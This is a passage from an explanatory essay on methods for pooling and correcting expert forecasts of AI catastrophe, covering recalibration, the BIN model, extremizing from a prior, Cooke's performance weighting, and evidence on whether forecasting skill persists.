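The order of correcting and combining matters when the organiser averages probabilities. If two respondents say 10% and 50% and the correction halves the odds, correcting first gives 5.3% and 33.3%, whose mean is 19.3%. Averaging first gives 30%, which the correction turns into 17.6%. Averaging in log odds gives 14.3% in either order. With an odd number of respondents, the order doesn't affect the median either, because a shared correction with a positive slope preserves their ranking. This applies to most published surveys of AI risk, since they report medians.

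*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, raises a further objection to averaging corrected probabilities. It explains that the mean can be badly calibrated even when every individual probability is well calibrated, and that it tends more towards underconfidence the more the forecasters differ.

In Turner's study, applying the same correction to everyone and averaging log odds instead of probabilities accounts for 26.7 percentage points of the 28.2% improvement. Only the remaining 1.5 points, or 0.002 on the Brier score, depend on distinguishing between individuals. For comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the 21.9% improvement ran from 8.8% to 35.4%.

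The algebra also shows which personal differences can matter at all. If respondent i has a personal slope aᵢ and shift bᵢ, the average becomes

(1/n) Σ aᵢ·Lᵢ + (1/n) Σ bᵢ

If an organiser averages log odds and the same people answer every question, only the average of the personal shifts affects the result, so knowing whose shift is +1 and whose is −1 doesn't help. Individual shifts matter only when the panel changes from question to question, as it did on Turner's website. Personal slopes always matter, because each one acts as a weight on that respondent's log odds.

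Forecasts from AI models give a better test of personal slopes, since a model can answer thousands of questions. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) formed 1,121 pairs from 70 AI forecasters, with more than 1,000 questions in common for each pair. One of their rules multiplies each forecaster's log odds by its own coefficient and adds the results, so it has personal slopes but no shift. They fitted the coefficients on about half of the questions and tested them on the rest. The combined forecast was at least as accurate as both members in 91% of pairs, compared with 61% when they averaged the log odds.

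This supports personal slopes, but not correcting each respondent separately. Peng and colleagues fitted the two coefficients together, so each depends on what the other forecaster already contributes. They also tried recalibrating each forecaster alone, but this did not generally account for the gains from learned pooling.

### Corrections borrowed from other questions

A correction to an expert's probability of AI catastrophe would have to be based on their answers to questions about other subjects. The closest test of this approach with human experts involves economic forecasters.

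Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 2001 to 2017. (Budescu was also on Turner's team.) The 99 experts forecast inflation, economic growth and unemployment in the euro area by spreading their probability over bands, such as inflation between 2% and 2.4%. Han and Budescu corrected these forecasts with a slope but no shift, which stretches or shrinks each forecast around an even spread over the bands, as the binary version does around 50%.

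They first found the best slope for each forecast, given its outcome. That improved the scores by 45% to 57% on average, but nobody can do this in practice because it requires knowing the outcome in advance. For a realistic test, they took the slope that worked best for the panel's average forecast in the latest period with known outcomes and applied it to the next forecasts of the same kind. The table shows the average error before and after correction, measured with a variant of the Brier score that penalises near misses less (lower is better).

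| Forecast for | Inflation | Economic growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

For the current year, the correction cut the error by about a third and improved 79% of individual forecasts. It made almost no difference for next year's inflation and made the forecasts worse in every other case. One cause is delay, because the slope for a five-year forecast has to come from forecasts made at least five years earlier, when the economy and the panel may have been quite different. Correcting forecasts for 2100 in this way would require outcomes that won't be known until 2100.

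Han and Budescu had seventeen years of professional forecasts on three much-studied quantities, but they could not estimate a separate slope for each expert because the respondents changed from quarter to quarter. A one-off survey of AI researchers won't allow this either.

A correction learned on one set of questions can make the same forecaster worse on another. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) corrects an AI system's forecasts with one slope and shift shared across nine sources of questions, plus a separate adjustment for each source and a penalty that keeps those adjustments small. The system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. A correction learned on either source alone would have pushed its answers the wrong way on the other.

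A correction fitted to the respondent and the subject can help a great deal when the respondent is badly calibrated. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted a slope and shift to each AI model in each subject area. This lowered the Brier scores of four models without special training by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of three models trained for the task by at most 0.007. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) instead used a ready-made slope of √3 (about 1.73), on the grounds that AI models hedge towards 50%. This made the Brier score 1.7% worse.

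The Brier score also gives little evidence about how well a correction works near 1%, the range that matters most here. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, found that applying a slope and shift to the average of several forecasts gave the best results of the methods tried. The largest gains came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. Moving a 2% forecast to 1% halves the estimated risk but changes the score by only 0.0003 if the event doesn't happen. A correction could therefore score very well mostly by improving middling probabilities and still be badly wrong near 1%.

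Applying Turner's shared slope and shift to the XPT's AI specialists lowers their median probability of catastrophe by 2100 from 12% to 4.7%. But the formula is based on volunteers' forecasts of whether political and economic events would happen within a few months, and nothing shows that AI specialists err in the same way when judging the rest of the century.

### Bias, information and noise

Adjusting answers with a slope and a shift can improve them without explaining what was wrong with them. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a model to separate the causes of error in *Bias, Information, Noise*. Some of the same researchers later used this BIN model, named after its three components, to study pooling rules. The paper introduces the model with a coin example.

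A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. With nothing else to go on, the right answer is 25%. Each component changes the answers in its own way:

- **Information.** A forecaster who hears the result of the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. The answers vary, but the variation tracks the outcome.
- **Bias.** A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is too high every time.
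- **Noise.** A forecaster who hears about an unrelated toss, and takes it for the first one, also says 0% or 50%. These answers have the same average and the same spread as the informed forecaster's, but they have nothing to do with the outcome.

Nobody could tell the informed forecaster from the noisy one without seeing the outcomes of many rounds.

The full model replaces the coins with continuous quantities:

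1. Every event has a hidden total of all the signals for and against it, which follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The event happens if the total is above zero. The average of the totals depends on how often such events happen.
2. Each forecaster forms a reading of that total. Bias is the difference between the average reading and the average total.
3. Information is the covariance between the reading and the total, or how far the two move together. It runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing, to 1, for someone who knows everything.
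4. Noise is the rest of the reading's variance. It has no upper limit.
5. The forecaster converts the reading into a probability by dividing it by √(1 − information) and finding the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the result.

The last step assumes that forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for them, and their answers would no longer show how large either had been. The model also assumes that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise.

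The data came from the geopolitical tournaments already described, with forecasts made 30 days before each outcome. Satopää and colleagues coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. They compared people with and without about an hour of instruction in probability, people working alone and in teams, and ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. For each comparison, they estimated how much of the better group's advantage came from each component. Because the components interact, each one's share depends on the order in which they change, so they averaged over all six possible orders.

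| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teams instead of individuals, untrained | 0.22 → 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teams instead of individuals, trained | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
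| Superforecasters instead of untrained individuals | 0.19 → 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

The percentages are shares of the weaker group's expected Brier score. Lower noise contributed the most in every comparison. The training was designed to reduce biases such as ignoring base rates, but it worked almost entirely by making people's answers less erratic. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all noise would cut the ordinary groups' Brier scores by about half, and that either removing all bias or supplying all the missing information would cut them by about a quarter.

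These results favour plain averaging more than individual correction, since averaging already removes independent noise. But untrained individuals in the comparison with superforecasters also had a bias of 0.36, meaning that someone with no information and no noise would put a 20% event at 32%. The superforecasters' estimated bias was −0.09, small enough that it might be zero, so correcting them for bias would achieve little on questions of this kind.

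Even superforecasters' bias changed over time. About ten days before the outcomes, they became more biased than ordinary trained teams, and their average forecast fell below the rate at which changes happened. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were gambling. A forecaster who believes 5% but states 0.5% gains slightly on most questions, and many small gains can win a tournament. If so, a correction learned from tournament forecasts partly adjusts for this incentive to gamble.

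The BIN model attributes overconfidence to noise, which pushes answers too far from the base rate, and uses "bias" only for answers that are too high or too low overall. In these terms, a shift mainly corrects for bias, and a slope below 1 corrects for noise.

Satopää and colleagues say the model supports no statements about individual forecasters. Its estimates describe group averages, and the comparisons used 87 to 191 questions, with at least 50 or so people in a typical group on each question. A version for individuals would need to estimate what every pair of forecasters knows in common, and those estimates would have to be consistent with one another. For example, two people can't each hold more than half of all the information and share none of it. Satopää and colleagues think such models are attainable but will need considerable technical innovation. They also say that separating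 bias from noise in forecasts of a single event is arguably impossible.

With AI models, an analyst can avoid part of this problem by asking the same model the same question many times. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of one model with different scoring rules. They collected five answers from each version on 965 questions with known outcomes and compared each version with the untrained model. Two versions had almost the same Brier score, 0.1648 and 0.1653, and others were close behind, but similar scores came from different mixtures of bias, information and noise. This kind of comparison can diagnose an individual respondent's errors, but it requires many repeated answers, and this one covered only questions that resolve within about three months.

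Noise raises the average of small probabilities, which can also look like bias. Suppose a respondent's sound judgement of a risk is 0.1%, but their stated log odds vary around that judgement in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Typical answers would be 0.04% or 0.27%, and the average answer would be about 0.1% × e^(1/2), or 0.16%. An organiser who averages the probabilities would conclude that this person overstates the risk by 60%, even though their log odds are right on average.

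The right correction therefore depends on the pooling rule. Dividing by 1.6 corrects the result if the organiser averages probabilities. Averaging log odds already gives the correct 0.1%, which the same division would bias down to 0.06%.

### The panel of five, corrected

The panel described earlier gave probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 3.5%. Suppose an organiser somehow learns that some of these people misstate their odds by a factor of four, or 1.39 in log odds. Three cases show when knowing this would matter.

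In the first case, the respondents with the lowest and highest estimates err in opposite directions. The one who said 0.1% should have said 0.4%, and the one who said 50% should have said 20%. The first correction raises the sum of the log odds by 1.39 and the second lowers it by 1.39, so the pooled estimate stays at 3.5%.

If only the person at 50% overstates the odds fourfold, the sum of the log odds falls from −16.64 to −18.03, the average falls to −3.61, and the pooled probability becomes 2.6%. If all five overstate the odds fourfold, the average falls by 1.39, the natural log of 4, to −4.71, and the pooled probability becomes 0.9%.

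| Who is corrected | Geometric mean of odds | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.5% | 5% | 13.2% |
| 0.1% raised to 0.4%, 50% lowered to 20% | 3.5% | 5% | 7.3% |
| 50% lowered to 20% | 2.6% | 5% | 7.2% |
| All five lowered | 0.9% | 1.3% | 4.9% |

The mean of the probabilities depends mostly on the highest answers, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. An organiser who reports means therefore has the most to gain from checking those answers.

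When probabilities are pooled by the geometric mean of odds, correcting one of n respondents by a factor of four changes the pooled odds by a factor of 4^(1/n). That factor is 1.32 in a panel of five and 1.05 in a panel of 30, like the XPT's AI specialists. If one of those specialists overstated the odds fourfold, correcting the error would lower a pooled 12% to about 11.5%. If all 30 did, the right figure would be 3.3%. The shared error is the one worth finding, and an organiser who knew its size could get the same result by correcting the pooled figure directly.

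## The case for adjusting only the combined figure

An organiser who adjusts only the pooled figure needs one or two numbers instead of a set for each respondent. This adjustment can also correct an error that would not show up in checks on individuals. Even when every respondent is well calibrated, the pooled probability can be too close to 50% because each has seen only part of the evidence. The usual remedy is extremizing, which in its simplest form multiplies the pooled log odds by a factor above 1, moving the probability away from 50%.

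### Why an average can be too timid

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that moving the mean forecast of international events away from 50% improved its Brier score. They noticed this before they could fully explain it, and at first attributed it to noise, which pulls the mean towards 50% near the ends of the probability scale.

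Neither the median nor the average of log odds has this problem. The median does not move if equal numbers of people err upwards and downwards, and equal errors in opposite directions cancel in log odds. Yet when Baron and colleagues extremized the median, its score also improved, and the shape of the scale could not explain that improvement.

They concluded that the rest of the timidity comes from missing evidence. A forecaster who knows that other evidence exists should stay fairly close to 50%, because the unseen evidence might point the other way. This is sound judgement, but the other forecasters may have some of the missing evidence. If five people start from 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5, each correctly says 60%. Someone with all five pieces would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and reach 88%, but the mean, median and geometric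 mean of odds of the five answers are all 60%.

Baron and colleagues estimated the size of both effects with data from the first year of the geopolitical tournaments, in which 1,973 people answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each of 80 yes-or-no questions, they split the forecasters into halves by self-rated expertise. They then looked for the factor that gave the best Brier score.

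| Forecasters | Pooled by | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert half | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert half | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert half | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert half | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

For the more expert half, switching from the mean to the median lowers the best factor from 2.43 to 1.78, because the median needs no correction for the ends of the scale. In Baron and colleagues' model, the remaining 1.78 reflects missing evidence and implies that these forecasters stated log odds about 56% as large as the group's full evidence would have justified. The figure for the less expert half was 43%, as one would expect of people who think they are missing more evidence.

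These gains are somewhat overstated because the factors were chosen and scored on the same questions. Baron and colleagues also left out two questions, one as a near miss and one as misleading. The mean forecast on the misleading question was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing makes such a forecast worse, so leaving the question out favours a larger factor.

The best factor is also hard to estimate. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) fitted a single factor to the average log odds of more than 1,300 forecasters and found a plausible range of 1.16 to 3.92. That uncertainty is tolerable for middling probabilities, since a pooled 70% becomes between 73% and 97%. But the panel of five's 3.5% could become anything from 2.1% to less than one in 400,000.

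### Moving away from a prior

All these factors push probabilities away from 50%. This makes sense if the forecasters' prior, the probability they would have given without evidence, is 50%, but for many events it is not. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. They therefore define extremizing as moving the average further from the prior, whether the average is above or below it.

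The prior matters because it determines how much evidence an answer implies. Suppose five people each say 2%, based on separate evidence. If they all started from 2%, they have learned nothing and the right pooled answer is 2%. If they started from 1%, each has found evidence that roughly doubles the odds, and doubling the odds five times gives about 25%. If they started from 50%, each has found evidence that divides the odds by 49, and together these bring the probability down to about one in 280 million.

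The general formula is

adjusted log odds = prior log odds + factor × (pooled log odds − prior log odds)

With a prior of 50%, the prior log odds are 0, so the formula just multiplies the pooled log odds by the factor. The five-member panel's pooled log odds are −3.33, which is a probability of 3.5%. The table applies a moderate factor of 1.5 from three starting points.

| Prior | Prior log odds | Distance to the pooled figure | 1.5 × distance | Adjusted log odds | Adjusted probability |
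|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −3.33 | −4.99 | −4.99 | 0.7% |
| 1% | −4.60 | +1.27 | +1.90 | −2.70 | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | +3.58 | +5.37 | −1.54 | 17.7% |

The five answers and the factor are the same in every row, yet the highest result is 26 times the lowest. By comparison, this panel's figure varied only from 3.5% to 13.2% across the mean, median and geometric mean of odds. Extremizing lowers the estimate if the prior is above 3.5% and raises it if the prior is below 3.5%. Nobody has measured the prior for AI catastrophe, so an organiser who extremizes cannot tell whether the adjustment should raise or lower the estimate.

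An organiser who knows the outcomes of past questions can fit the correction to them without choosing a prior. The formula is a slope and a shift, like the corrections applied to individual respondents, with the factor as the slope and −(factor − 1) × prior log odds as the shift. Fitting both directly also corrects for any bias the respondents share. For Turner's website volunteers, the slope was 1.16 and the shift was −0.70. If the shift came only from extremizing, it would imply a prior of about 99%. That is implausibly high for questions such as whether Greece will default, so the shift was mainly correcting the volunteers' tendency to overestimate the chance of change.

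### A factor without past outcomes

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, use theory instead of past results to derive a factor for adjusting the mean. They study forecasts of quantities, such as next year's economic growth. If growth has averaged 3% and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, the mean prediction is 1.3%. Moving it 1.5 times as far from 3% gives 0.5%. The rationale is that the forecasts rest on separate reasons for pessimism, which averaging dilutes.

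The benchmark is an ideal forecaster who knows everything the experts know. Each pooling rule is judged by the share of that forecaster's improvement over the prior that it can guarantee, however an adversary distributes the evidence. With five experts, trusting one at random guarantees 20% and averaging guarantees 33.6%. Averaging and then moving the result away from the prior by the right constant factor guarantees 41.2%. No rule that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 36%, so knowing the prior helps. The best factor depends on the number of experts and approaches √3, about 1.73, as the panel grows.

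The guarantee requires that experts' evidence have diminishing returns, meaning roughly that each extra expert adds less the more the others have already revealed. The players dealt a jack, a queen and a king break this condition, because each answer reveals little alone but the answers together reveal everything. Even when the condition holds, no single constant is best for every panel. The best factor is 1 (no extremizing) when all the experts have the same evidence, and it is large when their evidence is entirely separate. The constant near 1.73 is a compromise for someone who does not know which case applies.

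The result reached forecasters mainly through Sevilla (2021), *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, which applied it to log odds and tested it on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing it away from a prior of 50% lowered the score to 0.111, and using a prior of 36% instead lowered it to 0.106. On these questions, changing the prior improved the score as much as extremizing from 50% did.

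The 36% is the share of those same questions that resolved "yes", which no forecaster could have known beforehand. Sevilla acknowledged this and found that the share had been fairly stable over time. Neyman, who read a draft, doubted that the theory carries over to log odds, questioned what "prior" means there, and thought the factor should ultimately come from data. Sevilla tentatively recommended extremizing from 50% and, more hesitantly, from a historical rate where that rate is steady, but AI catastrophe has no historical rate.

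### When the average is too bold

Two panels can give identical answers and still need different adjustments. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) gives an example in which someone draws a coin from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a toss land heads, and both correctly put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. The right pooled answer is 2/3 if they saw the same toss and 4/5 if they saw different tosses.

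Shared evidence can even make the average too extreme, in which case the right adjustment moves it back towards the prior. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this anti-extremizing. In one of their examples, two experts judge whether the next borrower in a group will default, starting with no idea of the group's default rate. After seeing k defaults among n borrowers, the right probability is (k+1)/(n+2), which is 50% before any evidence. The first expert has seen two borrowers default and says 75%. The second has seen one default and one repayment and says 50%, so the mean is 62.5%.

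If the experts saw four different borrowers, three of whom defaulted, the right answer is 4/6, or 66.7%. If they had one borrower in common, there were only three borrowers, two of whom defaulted, and the right answer is 3/5, or 60%. The mean is too low in the first case. In the second it is too high because it counts the shared default twice.

Lichtendahl and colleagues also fitted their method to three statistical models' forecasts for more than a million home loans and about 73,000 used cars. It moved the average away from the base rate about 80% of the time and towards it the rest of the time. Even with that many outcomes to learn from, it improved accuracy by only about 1% over plain averaging.

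The 2016 paper by Satopää and colleagues shows how quickly the right factor falls as evidence overlaps. Suppose that each of five respondents holds a tenth of all the evidence that will decide an event. By their formula, the factor is 6.7 if no two people share anything, 1.7 if any two share half of what they know, and 1.1 if they share 90%. For 30 respondents who share 90%, it is still 1.1. (These factors multiply positions on a bell curve, which behave much like log odds.)

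They also prove that, however the evidence is distributed, a little extremizing is more likely to help than to harm unless everyone is equally well informed. This is the best general argument for always extremizing somewhat. But the proof relies on three assumptions that are doubtful for a rare event: every respondent is perfectly calibrated, answers contain no noise, and the prior is 50%.

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014), an earlier version of the same work, acknowledged that a factor learned from past outcomes has no clear use for a one-time event. Its alternative is to estimate the overlap from a single set of answers, taking answers far from 50% as a sign that respondents are well informed and answers close together as a sign that they share evidence. On a panel whose answers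 cluster around 2%, this method would imply that everyone is very well informed, when they may have started from a low prior and learned little.

### Measuring the factor for AI forecasters

An organiser can measure the factor for AI systems, because they can answer any number of questions that resolve soon. *AIA Forecaster*, the report from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes its system's habit of hedging towards 50%. Asked whether a swimming record would survive the following month, the system calculated that the record had a 0.13% chance of falling in any given week. It then lowered its probability that the record would survive to 97% to allow for unknowns. Multiplying the log odds of 97% by √3 gives 99.8%, much closer to what the system's calculation implied.

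The developers took the factor √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden to avoid tuning one to their own test. On 498 questions, applying it to the mean of ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A correction fitted to other questions from the same set did slightly better, at 0.1071. One fitted to a different set reached only 0.1104, about half the gain, which suggests that a measured factor can lose much of its benefit on a new set of questions, even for the same system.

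In hindsight, the best extremizing factor was 2.27 for the AI system and 1.72 for a group of superforecasters who had answered the same questions. The superforecasters' factor is almost exactly √3, though the theory behind √3 concerns people who hold different evidence and move away from a known prior. The AI system's agents all run on the same model, and its factor mostly corrects a habit of hedging towards 50%, which is why extremizing from 50% suits it. As the report warns, extremizing also makes any forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* found that a factor of √3 made another AI system's scores slightly worse.

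### Do the conditions hold for AI catastrophe?

The argument from the ends of the scale gives no reason to adjust most published figures, because they are medians. These include the XPT and LEAP figures and the usual headline figure from the survey by Grace and colleagues. The argument does apply to means, such as that survey's 16.2% or the MIT study's figures, but an organiser who has the individual answers can use the median or average the log odds instead.

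The argument from missing evidence requires that respondents know different things, but most of what they know about AI catastrophe is public. They read the same papers and essays, and the XPT's participants spent months reading each other's reasons. Satopää and colleagues advised in 2016 that the forecasts of close collaborators can simply be averaged. Lichtendahl and colleagues cite a finding by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner that extremizing does little for teams of superforecasters who share information well. Some respondents, such as staff at AI companies, may have seen unpublished results, but surveys do not measure how much those results affected their answers.

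Baron and colleagues add that forecasts need less extremizing on questions with more irreducible uncertainty, which no available evidence could settle. Much of the uncertainty about AI in 2100 is probably of this kind. Pooling more people's forecasts cannot resolve it, because nobody has the decisive evidence.

The wide disagreement among respondents is the best evidence on the other side. Satopää and colleagues count two people as differently informed if they draw on different parts of the same material, as when one viewer of a campaign speech attends to its content and another to the audience's reaction. Two readers of the same essay on AI risk could differ in the same way. Neyman, commenting under Sevilla's post, suspected that extremizing makes less sense the more closely forecasts agree, since agreement suggests shared evidence. By that reasoning, a panel whose answers differ a hundredfold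 needs a lot of extremizing, unless the spread is mostly noise or bias. Those also produce wide disagreement, and extremizing would amplify whatever part of them survives averaging.

If the experts share 90% of their evidence, the choice of prior hardly matters. With an adjustment factor of 1.1, the XPT specialists' median of 12% for catastrophe by 2100 falls to about 10% if the prior is 50% and rises to about 14% if the prior is 2%. With a factor of 1.5, it falls to 4.8% or rises to 25%.

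The 2% in that comparison is the superforecasters' median, rounded from 2.13%. Using it follows a suggestion from a commenter under Sevilla's post, who proposed asking calibrated non-specialists to answer without much research and using their pooled answer as the prior for the specialists. The XPT's superforecasters do not fit this proposal well, because they had already spent months discussing the specialists' arguments. A panel recruited for the purpose could fit better, and the prior could also come from meta-predictions.

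The same commenter suggested using an earlier survey's result on the same question as the prior. If last year's panel said 3% and this year's says 5%, extremizing by a factor of 1.5 gives 6.4%. This method extremizes only what respondents have learned since the earlier survey. It also treats last year's 3% as correct, so any bias that both panels share remains in the result.

Lichtendahl and colleagues define the prior to include whatever the organiser and the respondents all know, which suggests a simpler way to handle the arguments that everyone has read. An organiser who has read the standard arguments about AI risk should start from the probability that those arguments alone would support. If most respondents have little other evidence, that probability is close to their pooled answer, so extremizing the pooled answer away from it changes almost nothing.

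## The case for weighting respondents by track record

Weighting by track record changes how much each stated probability counts, but not the probability itself. Its supporters argue that people who judged well in the past will probably judge well again, so an organiser should identify them and give their answers more influence. To do this, the organiser needs respondents' answers to resolved questions, preferably on a closely related subject.

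Weighting is cruder than correction because it reduces an expert's influence instead of undoing their errors, and so loses some of what the expert knows. But with weighting, the organiser only needs to know how large each expert's errors tend to be, not what kind they are.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, set out the best-known version of this approach in 1991. Researchers have used his "classical model" to estimate volcanic hazards, the burden of food-borne disease and the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea-level rise. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas. The procedure has six steps:

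1. **Seed questions.** The analyst chooses questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each one, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.
2. **Calibration score.** The three numbers create four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst finds the share sₖ that actually fell in each bin, compares it with the expected share pₖ, and computes T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ), where N is the number of seed questions. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.
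3. **Information score.** For each seed question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, and widens it by 10% on each side. The expert's information is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), where rₖ is the share of the interval that bin k covers. Narrow ranges score higher than wide ones. The analyst averages the result over all the seed questions.
4. **Weight.** Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.
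5. **Cut-off.** Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight at all. To set the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the value that gives the best score.
6. **Pooling.** The analyst takes the weighted mean of the experts' distributions for the question of interest.

Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. One gives wide ranges and the other narrow ones.

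| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| Typical low, median and high values | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in the four bins | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Share of the weight | 95% | 5% |

The bold expert's ranges are much more informative, but they missed the truth 8 times out of 20 when they should have missed about 2. Calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few, so the weights depend mostly on calibration. Any calibration cut-off between 0.006 and 0.62 would exclude the bold expert.

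The weights also depend on the number of seed questions. With only ten questions and the same proportions in each bin, the calibration scores would be 0.83 and 0.10, and the weights 62% and 38%.

Cooke's method leaves each expert's judgements unchanged. Colson and Cooke (2017) prefer "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* because engineers tend to assume that "calibration" means the analyst adjusts the experts as one would adjust an instrument.

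### The record against equal weights

Colson and Cooke collected 33 studies in which professionals used the model between 2006 and March 2015. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Within a panel, the best calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst. On the seed questions, the weighted combination scored better than equal weights in all but one study.

That comparison favours the weights, because the same seed questions both set and tested them. A proper test needs different questions, but the answers to the questions of interest rarely become known, so researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Clemen, who first raised the issue, found that the weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and then to 40, and found that the weighted combination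 did worse on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, averaging over every possible split. The weighted combination had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If weighting made no difference, a result at least this good would occur about one time in a thousand.

The weighted combination's advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. With 80% of the questions used for training, its information was about double that of equal weights, but its calibration score was only 75% as high. Its combined score, the product of the two, was therefore about 1.5 times as high. That trade may suit someone who wants a narrow range, but a government preparing for a disaster may prefer the better-calibrated answer, even if it is vaguer.

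Other tests measure how close the pooled estimate comes to the truth. According to *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"*, Eggstaff and colleagues tried every way of splitting the seed questions in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke report that the true answer was closer to the performance-weighted combination's median than to the equally weighted one's in 74% of the resulting 75 million predictions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that performance weights improved point predictions by 43%, while combining the experts' distributions with equal weights improved them by 29%, about two thirds as much.

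Weighting does better in these results than in economics, where a plain average often beats estimated weights. Differences between the panels may explain this. Some of Cooke's experts are so badly calibrated that just excluding them helps, and that requires much less data than finding the best weight for each of several similar forecasters.

The method still depends heavily on the seed questions, and critics have long objected that the weights change when the analyst picks different ones. Calleo adds that related seed questions carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If all the seeds depend on the same trend and it changes unexpectedly, a well-calibrated expert will miss many at once and appear to have made many separate mistakes.

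In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the seed questions were related. In three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil markets and growth, 18 to 21 seed questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more related questions does not solve the problem, because in Calleo's model, if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them gives no more information than about 15 independent questions.

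A panel on AI catastrophe would be especially sensitive to these choices because its answers are so spread out. Suppose only two of the panel's five members passed the cut-off and got equal weight. The pooled probability would be 0.55% if they were the two with the lowest estimates, 0.1% and 1%, and 30% if they were the two with the highest, 10% and 50%.

### How stable forecasting skill is

Track records are useful only if skill persists. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu tested this in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), using two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting competition sponsored by the US government. In 2018, 326 volunteers forecast 188 questions, and in 2019, 547 paid online workers forecast 398. The questions stayed open for about 68 days on average in the first season and 87 in the second.

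They measured skill in three ways. The simplest compared each person's accuracy with the average on the same question. Another also adjusted for how early each forecast was made, since forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. The most elaborate used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives more weight to questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones.

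People who did well on the first half of the questions tended to do well on the second half. Depending on the measure, the correlation between the two halves was 0.36 to 0.40 in 2018 and 0.54 to 0.66 in 2019. Skill therefore persists, but a ranking based on one half-season would still misplace many people.

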